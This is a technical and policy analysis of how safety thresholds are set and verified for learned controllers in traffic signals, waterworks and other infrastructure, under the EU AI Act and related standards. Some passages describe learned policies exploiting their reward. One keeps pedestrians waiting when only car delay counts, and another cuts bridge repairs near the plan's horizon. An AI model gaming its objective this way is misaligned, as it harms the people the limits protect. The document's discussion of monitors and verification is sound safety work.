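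When the monitor detects a fault, it makes the signals flash. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends flashing red in every direction, which drivers treat as a stop sign. This is much safer than two conflicting greens, but it causes long queues at a busy junction. In Chicago, an electrician then has to visit the junction and reset the timing.

Chicago's monitors also check the yellow and trigger flashing red if it lasts less than 2.7 seconds. A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown acts before the plant reaches its safety limit, but Chicago's monitors act only after the yellow has fallen below the 3-second minimum, too late to help the driver who got it. The 0.3-second gap keeps small timing errors from triggering flashing red, but it also means the monitors guard against gross faults and do not enforce the minimum.

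The separate device would not catch a badly chosen setting. A 3-second yellow on a 45 mph road would pass its check, although the formula for yellow times requires 4.3 seconds. A check for conflicting signals would also miss a pedestrian clearance time of 10 seconds, which is too short for a 60-foot crossing, because the cross traffic would get its green after the pedestrian signal had changed to a steady hand. Someone has to compare the settings with the width and speed of each road.

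### Chicago's 2.9-second yellows

In 2014 Chicago had a dispute over a tenth of a second of signal timing. The city ran the traffic signals, decided which red-light camera photographs counted as violations, and collected the fines. Its cameras had produced 5 million tickets and more than $520 million since 2003.

Until early 2014, the contractor Redflex rejected any photograph taken after a yellow light of less than 3 seconds, at the city's request. Xerox took over the cameras in February, and the city told it to accept yellows of 2.9 seconds without announcing the change. The city's transportation department defended the change by citing the NEMA standard, which allows a signal's timer to be off by up to 0.1 seconds, so a yellow set to 3 seconds could last 2.9 even if the equipment was working properly.

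| Yellow time | Significance in Chicago |
|---|---|
| 3.0 seconds | The recommended minimum, and the cut-off for tickets before and after the dispute |
| 2.9 seconds | The shortest yellow the equipment standard allows from a timer set to 3.0, and the cut-off for tickets for much of 2014 |
| 2.7 seconds | The point below which the monitor triggers flashing red |

The city's change to which photographs it accepted produced about 77,000 tickets, worth $7.7 million in fines at $100 each. *City Watchdog Slams Management of Red-Light Camera Program* (Brockway, 2014) traces this figure to the transportation department's response to a review by the city's inspector general, though reports often credit it to the inspector general. The inspector general concluded that the city had not shortened yellows to catch more drivers at the intersections under review, so the title of the ABA Journal's *Chicago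 generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* is misleading.

The inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, saw no sign that the city had meant to be unfair, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014). Some of the yellows may also have been closer to 3 seconds than recorded, because Xerox's system dropped every digit after the first decimal place, turning 2.999 into 2.9. Some judges who heard drivers' appeals still dismissed the tickets. One alderman, Scott Waguespack, asked whether the change was "a money decision or a safety decision", and nobody had published a reason that would have answered him.

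The city suspended the practice in September. By late October it had permanently restored the 3-second cut-off, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Statement to City Council Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety* (2014).

The department was right that timers are imperfect, but it made drivers bear the error. It could have set the yellow to 3.1 seconds, so that even a timer running 0.1 seconds short would give drivers the full 3. A margin for measurement error should protect the people the limit is meant to protect. Chicago later changed another margin in drivers' favor. In March 2017, according to the Chicago Department of Transportation's *Red Light Camera Program*, it increased the time a light must have been red before the camera records a violation from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds.

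The dispute suggests that an operator can change a threshold without the public's knowledge and without recording why. It is weak evidence that operators loosen limits for money, since the inspector general found no such motive.

Another threshold in the same programme changed without the city noticing. The cameras were supposed to ignore cars going slower than 15 mph, but for about seven weeks in 2011 one camera recorded cars going as slowly as 5 mph, which led to 1,618 extra tickets. A technician checked the camera during that period and noted no problem with the trigger speed. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014) could not rule out deliberate manipulation of the cameras, because some maintenance records were missing. Redflex had kept them on roadside computers, and Xerox had erased the hard drives to reuse them.

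Ferguson suggested publishing the camera settings and announcing any changes. A city with a learned signal controller could do the same with its minimum timings, and keep the record where its contractors cannot erase it.

### Learned signal control

Recent research on learned signals reports large reductions in delay in simulators. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tested a controller at one simulated junction with traffic patterns from real roads. The controller cut average delay by 46% compared with fixed timings and 34% compared with an actuated signal. It allocated green time within what the paper calls "realistic signal timing constraints".

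*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used the eight-phase layout of real US signal controllers, which separates movements that would collide. Its controller reduced average delays by 11–32%, depending on the direction of travel, compared with an actuated signal that the researchers had optimised. These figures are probably a better guide to the possible reductions in delay than those from many earlier studies, which used simplified timings. The paper lists several problems to solve before learned control is ready for deployment, including too little testing under varying traffic.

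*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) raises a similar concern about traffic unlike anything in training, such as the traffic when a crowd leaves a stadium. It adds that a controller should work on a new road network without being retrained from scratch. None of these simulations shows how well a learned controller would keep to its limits on a real street.

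The fixed timings would be fairly easy to enforce because the system sets the length of a yellow directly and doesn't have to predict it, as with the action limits in the cooling plants. The learned software can request the next green, and a conventional controller can time the yellow and the pedestrian signals before granting it. If the learned software responded badly to unusual traffic, it might cause a traffic jam, but it could not shorten the yellow.

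The developer would still need to limit how long pedestrians wait, because the manual's pedestrian timings fix only how long they get to cross. Suppose 30 cars a minute use a main road, and stopping them for a pedestrian takes 24 seconds. About 12 cars arrive in that time and wait an average of 12 seconds, for a total delay of at least 144 seconds. If the reward counts only delays to cars, stopping them just for the pedestrian lowers it. The best policy under that reward is to keep the pedestrian waiting until a car on the side street also needs a green, which might take half an hour on a quiet night.

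The city should set a maximum wait for pedestrians, perhaps 90 seconds, and have the conventional controller enforce it. Counting pedestrians' delays in the reward would also help, but the delay to a long line of cars could still outweigh one pedestrian's wait.

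## The EU AI Act, where the developer defines the metrics and thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers systems as different as hiring software and power grids, will also apply to learned traffic signal controllers. It requires the developer, which it calls the "provider", to choose metrics and thresholds, test the controller against them and declare its accuracy to the operator, or "deployer". The Act contains no figures like the minimum yellow light time that the American national traffic manual recommends.

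### Which controllers are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of electricity, gas, heating and water (Annex III, point 2).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) changed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only optimises performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

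Developers usually sell learned controllers to save energy, chemicals or time, so a controller's classification depends mainly on what happens when it fails. A controller that doses coagulant at a waterworks saves money, but too small a dose could let parasites through. The controller therefore looks like a safety component under the wording of the amendments.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out two months before the amendments, point towards the opposite answer. They exclude from the high-risk category systems that optimise efficiency or cost without directly protecting the infrastructure, and they advise considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A developer could therefore argue that a run-time monitor takes the controller out of the high-risk category. If the monitor were a conventional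 device, the Act's high-risk duties would then apply to neither the monitor nor the controller. An authority should accept that argument only if someone has tested the monitor with a controller that misbehaves.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page, gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals |
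| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions about load or shutdowns | Forecasts demand to optimise the grid |
| Data centres and networks | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts network load |

A learned signal controller is therefore high-risk in the Commission's view. A cooling controller in a data centre is harder to classify, because its purpose is to save energy, but overheating could damage the servers and the definition covers property. Some of the examples are also hard to tell apart. Software that detects anomalies on the grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it only flags something for a human operator to check.

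The guidelines also require that a member state has identified the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same system falls outside the high-risk category when any other operator uses it. A small waterworks might therefore get none of the Act's protection for a controller that is high-risk in the nearest city, although it probably has less expertise to check the controller itself. Operators need not tell developers whether they are critical entities. The Commission says developers can comply anyway, or buyers can demand compliance in the contract.

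The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and it plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software firm Secure Privacy (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that even the final version will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### The duties that involve numbers

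Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For a waterworks, the metric might be the share of months in which the plant exceeds its turbidity limit, and the threshold might be 1%.

The threshold in Article 9 is a pass mark for the finished controller and is separate from the constraint threshold, d, which guides training. A developer might train with d = 4 cloudy readings a month to pass a test that allows 9. The Act is right to require tests of the finished controller, since it may exceed d.

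Article 9's requirement that metrics and thresholds be "prior defined" stops a developer from running the final test and then setting the pass mark at whatever the controller achieved. But developers test throughout training and know roughly what to expect. A developer whose controller fails in 3% of simulated months can set the allowed failure rate at 5%. The developer can also choose a metric that is easier to pass, because a test of the average can miss a few terrible runs. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and the developer makes that judgment.

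Legal limits in other laws still apply. The EU's Drinking Water Directive, for example, gives the same turbidity figures as the US rules. The developer's threshold therefore sets only how reliably the controller must keep the water within those figures.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer has to declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. For a controller, "accuracy" could mean the average error of its temperature predictions. But a controller that predicts well on ordinary days and badly in a heatwave can still have a low average error. An operator would learn more from how often the plant exceeds its limit.

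The same article requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The wording fits software that assesses people, where a biased decision can later become training data. A controller's outputs always affect its later inputs, because that is how control works, but it can still learn the wrong behavior from data it generated.

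Suppose a controller cuts the coagulant dose during a clear winter, as happened on the pilot plant at Drayton Valley, and then retrains on the winter's records. Those records show clear water at low doses, so the new version may treat coagulant as nearly useless when the snow melts and the river turns muddy. The developer could keep older storm data in every training set and stop the learning when the raw water is unlike the water in the records. Article 15 requires some such measure but sets no threshold for acceptable drift.

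Article 43 of the AI Act lets developers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. The developer checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration, without an outside certifier. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need outside certification. National authorities can demand the documents and act against a system that breaks the rules. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, approves an operator's methods before anyone uses them to set a limit. Under the AI Act, outsiders might not see how a developer chose its thresholds until they investigate an accident.

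### Which retraining needs a new assessment

A developer must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned correction to a display would not qualify, because it affects neither.

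Article 43 adds an exemption for systems that keep learning. Changes to the system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Controllers that retrain daily, like those Luo and colleagues tested in commercial buildings, would depend on this exemption.

It's unclear how much the developer has to determine in advance. On a loose reading, the developer need only document that the controller retrains every night on the plant's latest data. On a strict reading, the developer must also document how retraining may change the controller's behaviour. The strict reading fits the text better, because the exemption covers predetermined changes in performance, and a training schedule does not determine performance.

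Under the strict reading, the plan for a coagulant controller might say:

- Retraining may change the network's weights, but not the reward, the sensors or the limits.
- A new version must predict turbidity on a fixed set of storm days with an average error below 0.03 NTU.
- It must also pass every test from the first assessment, at the original pass marks.
- If it fails, the plant keeps the previous version.

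The developer should measure each version against fixed values like these. If the plan instead allowed each monthly version an error 5% larger than the last, the error could grow by 80% in a year without any single step looking substantial.

A controller that the developer retrains offline and updates every few months may not count as one that "continues to learn", so the special exemption might not cover it. That should make little difference, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the first assessment. The law therefore gives developers no reason to prefer continuous learning, which is harder to test.

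US regulators approve developers' plans for changing medical software, but under the AI Act the developer of an infrastructure controller both writes the plan and decides whether it is adequate. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. For learned controllers, the most useful guideline would be that a plan must limit the results of retraining.

### When an operator becomes the provider

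Under Article 25, an operator who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. Changing a threshold could count as a substantial modification. Suppose a developer tests a coagulant controller with turbidity limits from 0.05 to 0.15 NTU, documents that range and delivers the controller set to 0.10 NTU. The results below follow the most likely reading of the text, which no court has yet interpreted.

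| What the operator does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Raises the limit to 0.12 NTU | The developer planned for this, so the operator keeps its role |
| Raises the limit to 0.25 NTU | The tests no longer cover the controller, so the operator probably becomes the provider |
| Lowers the limit to 0.04 NTU | Also untested, but a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, for example because overdosing clogs the filters |
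| Relies on an energy-saving pump controller to prevent burst pipes | The new purpose makes the system high-risk and the operator its provider |

An operator is also much more likely to become a provider by accident if it can change a limit without retraining, as in Luo and colleagues' system, than if changing a limit requires retraining, as in Zhan and colleagues'.

An operator who becomes the provider has to assess the system's conformity, write the technical documentation and monitor the controller in use. Few waterworks could do this alone. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer stops being the provider of that system but must give the new provider documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways it can fail, and provide technical access for testing. The developer can be fined if it doesn't. This duty does not apply if the developer clearly stated that the system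 must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the operator in the table's last row might get no help.

The rule makes sense when an operator loosens a limit beyond what the developer tested. But it also discourages operators from correcting a limit they know is wrong for their plant, which gives the developer's default too much weight. Before buying, operators should agree with the developer on a tested range that includes the values they expect to need in bad weather or during maintenance.

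### The dates that now apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025 because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The amending regulation that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The new definition of a safety component |
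| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including infrastructure controllers |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write similar requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

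A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendments also exempt further units of the same "type and model" sold after that date, as long as the design stays the same. A developer who installs one controller in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that model for years without meeting the duties.

It's hard to say how this exemption applies to learned controllers. If a developer trains a separate neural network for each plant, it's unclear whether the tenth plant's controller is the same model as the first. The regulation also has no rule on whether nightly retraining changes the "design". It would be sensible to treat the reward, the limits and the training method as the design. The exemption would then continue through ordinary retraining but end if the developer changed the reward.

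### How far the standards have got

The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Two linked organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these European standards at the European Commission's request, through committees of national standards bodies. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers, a rule the Commission set out in its request for the AI standards.

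Only one standard supporting the Act is finished. It is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after it was cited in the Official Journal. It covers how a firm organises and documents its work, so a developer could follow it and still choose a poor threshold.

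The standard on risk management matters more for thresholds. It is still a draft, and the German public enquiry on it ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and gives a procedure for doing so, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

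Top management adopts a policy for setting the risk criteria. The developer then sets one criterion for the risk that remains from each hazard and another for the system as a whole, and keeps both up to date. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The developer also has to consider the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest research. Few plants have used learned controllers for long, so there may be little accepted practice to consult.

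A separate standard on accuracy has barely begun. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date and lists no draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned scope as "not specific to any particular sector", so the standard is unlikely to specify how accurate a waterworks controller must be.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by skipping the formal vote on a standard if its public enquiry goes well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When they skip the vote, they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first version may not include numerical limits that a water regulator asks for during the enquiry.

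### IEEE 2846 and the safe following distance

Engineers have had the same argument about automated driving, where a car has to make assumptions about other drivers. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from a professional body for engineers, lists the assumptions a safety model must include in common situations, such as how hard other drivers might brake or accelerate and how quickly they respond. The standard leaves the values to whoever uses it.

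The values matter a great deal, as a well-known safety model shows. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It calculates the smallest safe distance behind another car as:

distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, t is its response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car travels at speed w and brakes no harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

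In this table, both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s². Only the assumption about the front car changes.

| Hardest braking by the car in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 17 m |
| 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 10 m/s² | 38 m |

Two developers could comply with IEEE 2846 and use the same formula, yet one developer's cars would follow the vehicle ahead more than twice as closely as the other's. Both could truthfully say that their cars always kept a safe distance.

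Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors thought that regulation should determine these values. They added that the values could differ between human drivers and automated cars, which respond faster, and between dry and icy roads. Mobileye had an interest in this, because a car that kept to an official distance would be easier to defend after a crash. The argument is still good, because a longer distance protects passengers but slows traffic and leaves room for other cars to cut in, and these effects fall on many people who never bought the car.

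Regulators have since shown they can supply such numbers. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses a formula, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds, to define when a car must avoid hitting another that cuts in front of it.

### Leaving the values open

The best reason for leaving numbers out of the AI Act is that it covers too many kinds of system. No single error rate would suit both a traffic signal and software that ranks job applicants, and even Li and colleagues' simulated robots needed different ceilings. Leaving the values open also lets developers tighten their thresholds as methods improve, without waiting years for a new standard. These are the usual arguments for management-based rules, and they are convincing for constraint thresholds and margins.

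The arguments for leaving these choices to the developer are less convincing for the level of acceptable risk. The developer sets that level, tests the controller against it and certifies the result, and the public has no formal part in this. Infrastructure systems are also registered at national level, outside the EU's public database. The standards committees could have debated acceptable levels, but the draft standard on risk management leaves the decision to each firm.

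The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparently and inclusively these standards are written. The Commission replied that it reviews each standard before citing it in the Official Journal. The Commission may catch a bad procedure this way, but it can't check numbers that a standard doesn't contain.

The lack of a public threshold does less harm where another law already sets one. A waterworks has to meet its turbidity limits whatever the controller's developer considers acceptable, and the readings will show whether it does. The lack does more harm when failures are rare. For a controller that might cause a regional blackout, a developer could accept one every ten years rather than one every fifty, and nobody outside the firm would be likely to notice until a blackout happened.

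Regulators for each sector could fill part of the gap without setting every threshold. A water regulator could set the acceptable chance that a plant breaches legal limits in a given month and, as IEEE 2846 does for cars, list the assumptions a developer must state. These might include how fast the river can turn muddy, how far a turbidity meter can drift and how long a dosing pump might be out of service. The values would differ from plant to plant, but an engineer from another waterworks could point out which looked too optimistic.

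## How a threshold is verified before and during operation

Someone has to check whether a controller keeps to its threshold, no matter who sets it. Tests and proofs can provide evidence before the controller starts operating, and monitors and records can provide it afterwards. Some of these methods need only a working controller and a place to run it, but others need resources that usually only the developer has.

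### Counting failures in tests

The simplest method is to run the controller many times and count the failures. At a waterworks, a trial might be one month of operation, and a failure would be a month in which the plant breaks its turbidity limit. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

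n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time if each trial is a month at a real plant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 years |

Ruling out a small failure rate p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials if none of them fail, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials. For a 5% failure rate, a single failure raises the number of trials needed from 59 to 93.

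A regulator can run this test without understanding the neural network, but a controller has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A controller that fails in 1% of months has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail in fewer than 0.2% of months.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when the developer has tested many versions. If a developer trains 20 versions that each fail in 5% of months and tests them all, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should therefore have to report every version it tested.

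A simulator can run 30,000 months quickly, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. When a limit is too strict to test at the plant, one option is to test separately the failures that would have to occur together to cause harm. If harm requires both a controller error and a backup failure, 299 clean trials each of the controller and the backup would put both failure rates below 1%. The combined rate would then be below 0.01% as long as the two failures are independent, which they are not if the controller and the backup share a sensor.

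### Choosing the test conditions

The formula assumes that the trials have the same mix of conditions as the plant. Suppose one month in 50 has a severe storm, and a controller fails in a quarter of those months but never in the others. Its true failure rate is 0.5%. If the tests leave out storms, 30,000 trials without a failure will seem to show a rate below 0.01%, which is 50 times too low.

The diesel engine makers exploited a gap of this kind, but a developer could leave one by accident, for example by testing on the only two years of records the plant had. Someone who knows the river should choose the conditions, and the tester should report results for the difficult ones separately. Reporting a 25% failure rate in storms is much more useful to an operator than reporting a 0.5% average, because the operator can then switch the controller off when a storm is coming.

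### Certifying a trained policy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a test with three possible results. The plant can deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge. The method starts with a "deployment contract", which states the mix of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate and the fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% stressful, and the highest acceptable failure rate was 5%. The steps are:

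1. Run the policy in a simulator with problems such as sensor noise and delay. Concentrate on conditions that are likely under the contract and close to the border between success and failure.
2. Have a separate neural network, the certifier, estimate the policy's risk from these results.
3. Compare the certifier's estimates for 500 other policies with how those policies did in fresh simulations, and calculate an allowance for underestimates.
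4. Deploy the policy if the estimate plus the allowance is at most 5%. Reject it if the estimate alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstain.

For example, with an allowance of 2 percentage points, the plant would deploy a policy with an estimate of 2%, abstain on one at 4% and reject one at 6%.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant. Of the policies it deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 alternatives. It reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies and needed about 152 simulator runs to search for the border. Removing the option to abstain raised the unsafe share to 16.4%.

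The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits to 10% the chance that a policy is both unsafe and deployed, averaged over all policies that might come up for certification. If the method deployed only a fifth of policies, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. If fewer than 10% of policies were unsafe, deploying all of them would satisfy it.

The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same population as the 500 policies used for calibration, that the calibration simulations are fresh, and that the certifier does not change. A developer who submits the best of 20 policies violates the first assumption. Conditions also have to match the contract. When they differed by 10%, the unsafe share rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30%, it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%.

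The definition of failure would need changing before a regulator could use it. A simulated run fails if its score drops below 0.8. Half the score depends on the violation rate, and the other half depends on the worst outcomes and the recovery time. If both of these were perfect, the violation rate could reach 40% before the run counted as a failure. They would probably be poor in such a run, but defining failure by the legal limit would be much clearer.

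Few regulators could train 500 policies to calibrate a certifier, so the developer or a specialist laboratory would have to do most of the training and calibration. The operator and the regulator could still write the contract. Strawn and Sokol (2023) suggest in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* that statistical guarantees could support third-party assessment, and warn that developers who define safety on their own may fail to protect everyone. Jang and colleagues say their method should not replace existing certification in regulated sectors such as aviation.

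### Formal verification

Formal verification uses a mathematical model of the controller and the plant to calculate whether a limit holds in every situation the model contains. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a neural network that had learned to schedule 20 years of repairs for three bridges. The software began with the bridges' possible starting conditions, looked up the network's decision in each state and followed every possible outcome of that decision.

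The check covered 27,856 states in 51 seconds and found a 3.55% chance that a bridge would fail, although a policy with no failures was possible. At that rate, a test of 59 trials would have had a 12% chance of producing no failures.

Gross also found a flaw that ordinary tests could easily miss. When he made the network act as if it were always in the last four years of the plan, the chance of a failure rose to 7.5%. The network had apparently learned to spend less on repairs near the end, because failures after year 20 did not affect its reward.

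The number of possible states is the main obstacle. Each bridge has ten possible conditions, so three bridges have 1,000 combinations and ten bridges have 10 billion. The cooling controllers that Luo and colleagues tested read 50 measurements. Even if engineers rounded each one to ten levels, there would be 10^50 combinations. Considering only the states that the policy can reach helps, but in Gross's example this reduced the number only from 156,579 to 27,856.

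Some systems are also too complicated to model. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) says that verifying a controller for internet traffic would require a joint model of its neural network, the computer's operating system, the queues and the changing links.

An inspector who has the policy and the model can repeat a calculation like Gross's in a minute. The calculation doesn't test whether the model matches the real bridges, and Gross warns that his deterioration rates are artificial.

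### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case as a team develops the controller. It has six stages: the team defines the scope, sets safety requirements, plans the training and tests, trains the controller, verifies it and deploys it. If the controller fails at one stage, the team returns to an earlier one.

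A separate team writes the final test plan, and the developers cannot see it while they work. This makes it much harder to fit the controller to the test, whether by accident or on purpose.

Imrie and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in those zones could put the goods at substantial risk, so the limit was based on that risk rather than on what the controller could achieve.

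| Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The controller passed both sets of random trials but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage. The example shows the value of targeted tests, but its statistics are loose. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about four points, and showing that the true rate is at least 60% would take roughly 10,000 trials. The 57.6% could equally be due to chance. The limit of 20 steps also applies to each mission, and many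 missions could have exceeded it even though the average was 15.5.

Like Gross with the bridges, the verifiers checked a simplified model of the vehicle. In the published formulas, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped. Taken literally, the formulas require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The reported results make the intention clear, but in a real project this kind of mistake could lead to a correct proof of the wrong requirement.

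Someone outside the firm can review a safety case without repeating all the work behind it, but they need enough expertise to notice problems like these.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A run-time monitor watches a few measured quantities while a learned controller operates the plant. If one of them passes a trigger threshold, a switch gives control to a simpler, trusted controller, so nobody has to predict everything the learned controller will do. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the design to a 1998 paper on the "simplex architecture" and to a later description of it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

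The design now has an aviation standard, F3269, which the standards body ASTM wrote mainly for drones. The standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), distinguishes the bounds, which are the limits of safe operation, from the trigger threshold, which lies inside them and leaves time to recover. Passing the bounds means the protection has failed.

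The trigger for the invented chemical store shows how the margin works. The legal limit is 30 °C. If the cooling fails, the temperature rises by 0.2 °C a minute. The monitor takes one minute to respond, the backup cooling takes another nine to stop the rise, and the sensor may read 0.5 °C low. The trigger must then be at most:

30 − (0.2 × 10) − 0.5 = 27.5 °C

If the backup cooling ages and needs 14 minutes, the highest safe trigger falls to 26.5 °C, which is below the operator's own limit of 27 °C. The monitor would then start interrupting normal operation. The right response would be to repair the backup, though an operator might be tempted to raise the trigger again.

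The standard leaves both the trigger and the bound to the "designer", meaning whoever designs or integrates the system. This is reasonable for the trigger, which depends on delays and sensor errors. The designer should take the bound from the legal limit where it protects the public.

ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing the system from repeatedly switching back and forth. In the store, for example, the learned controller might regain control only once the temperature had fallen to 26 °C.

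### Why a monitor is easier to check

The store's monitor makes one comparison and operates one switch. An inspector can feed it readings of 27.4 and 27.6 °C, disconnect the sensor, and time how long the backup takes to start. Cities have long used a similar device to check their traffic lights. A learned controller may have thousands of weights, and no comparable set of checks covers everything it might do.

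The monitor can also stay the same when the learned controller changes. ASTM says the latest version of its standard lets developers upgrade the unproven software after certification with as little re-approval as possible. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 presentation by Collins Aerospace, recommends using formal methods where possible to prove the surrounding design correct, since the learned part may still behave unexpectedly.

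Nagarajan and colleagues say that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must still meet the standard of assurance that the learned function would otherwise have needed. If a mistake by the learned controller could be fatal, a cheap monitor that has not been tested for safety is not good enough.

The US Air Force uses this arrangement to protect F-16s from pilots' mistakes. In ASTM's account, the pilot takes the place of the unproven controller. When a crash is imminent, a ground-collision system takes over, flies the aircraft clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot.

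### Run-time protection for network controllers

Hè and colleagues studied learned controllers that regulate internet traffic, choose video quality and share jobs between servers. They first searched for realistic conditions in which each controller did much worse than conventional methods. The comparison excludes conditions in which any controller would do badly, such as a broken link.

The traffic controller, Sage, was only 1.7% worse than the best conventional method under normal conditions, but 63.8% worse in the bad cases that were found. For the job-sharing controller, Park, the gap was 0.3% under normal conditions and 43.5% in its bad cases. In one of these, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle.

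Hè and colleagues then compared the controllers' decisions with those of the conventional methods and derived simple rules. A rule for Sage makes the controller send data slightly faster or slower, but only in states it recognises as risky. The first set of rules closed 79–85% of the gaps across the three controllers. They then repeated the search several times, each time learning a new set of rules from scratch using all the data collected so far. By the end, the search could find a gap of only 3.8% for Sage.

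The rules also did better than retraining on the bad cases, which made Sage's normal gap up to 15 times larger. The rules ran within Sage's limit of ten milliseconds per decision.

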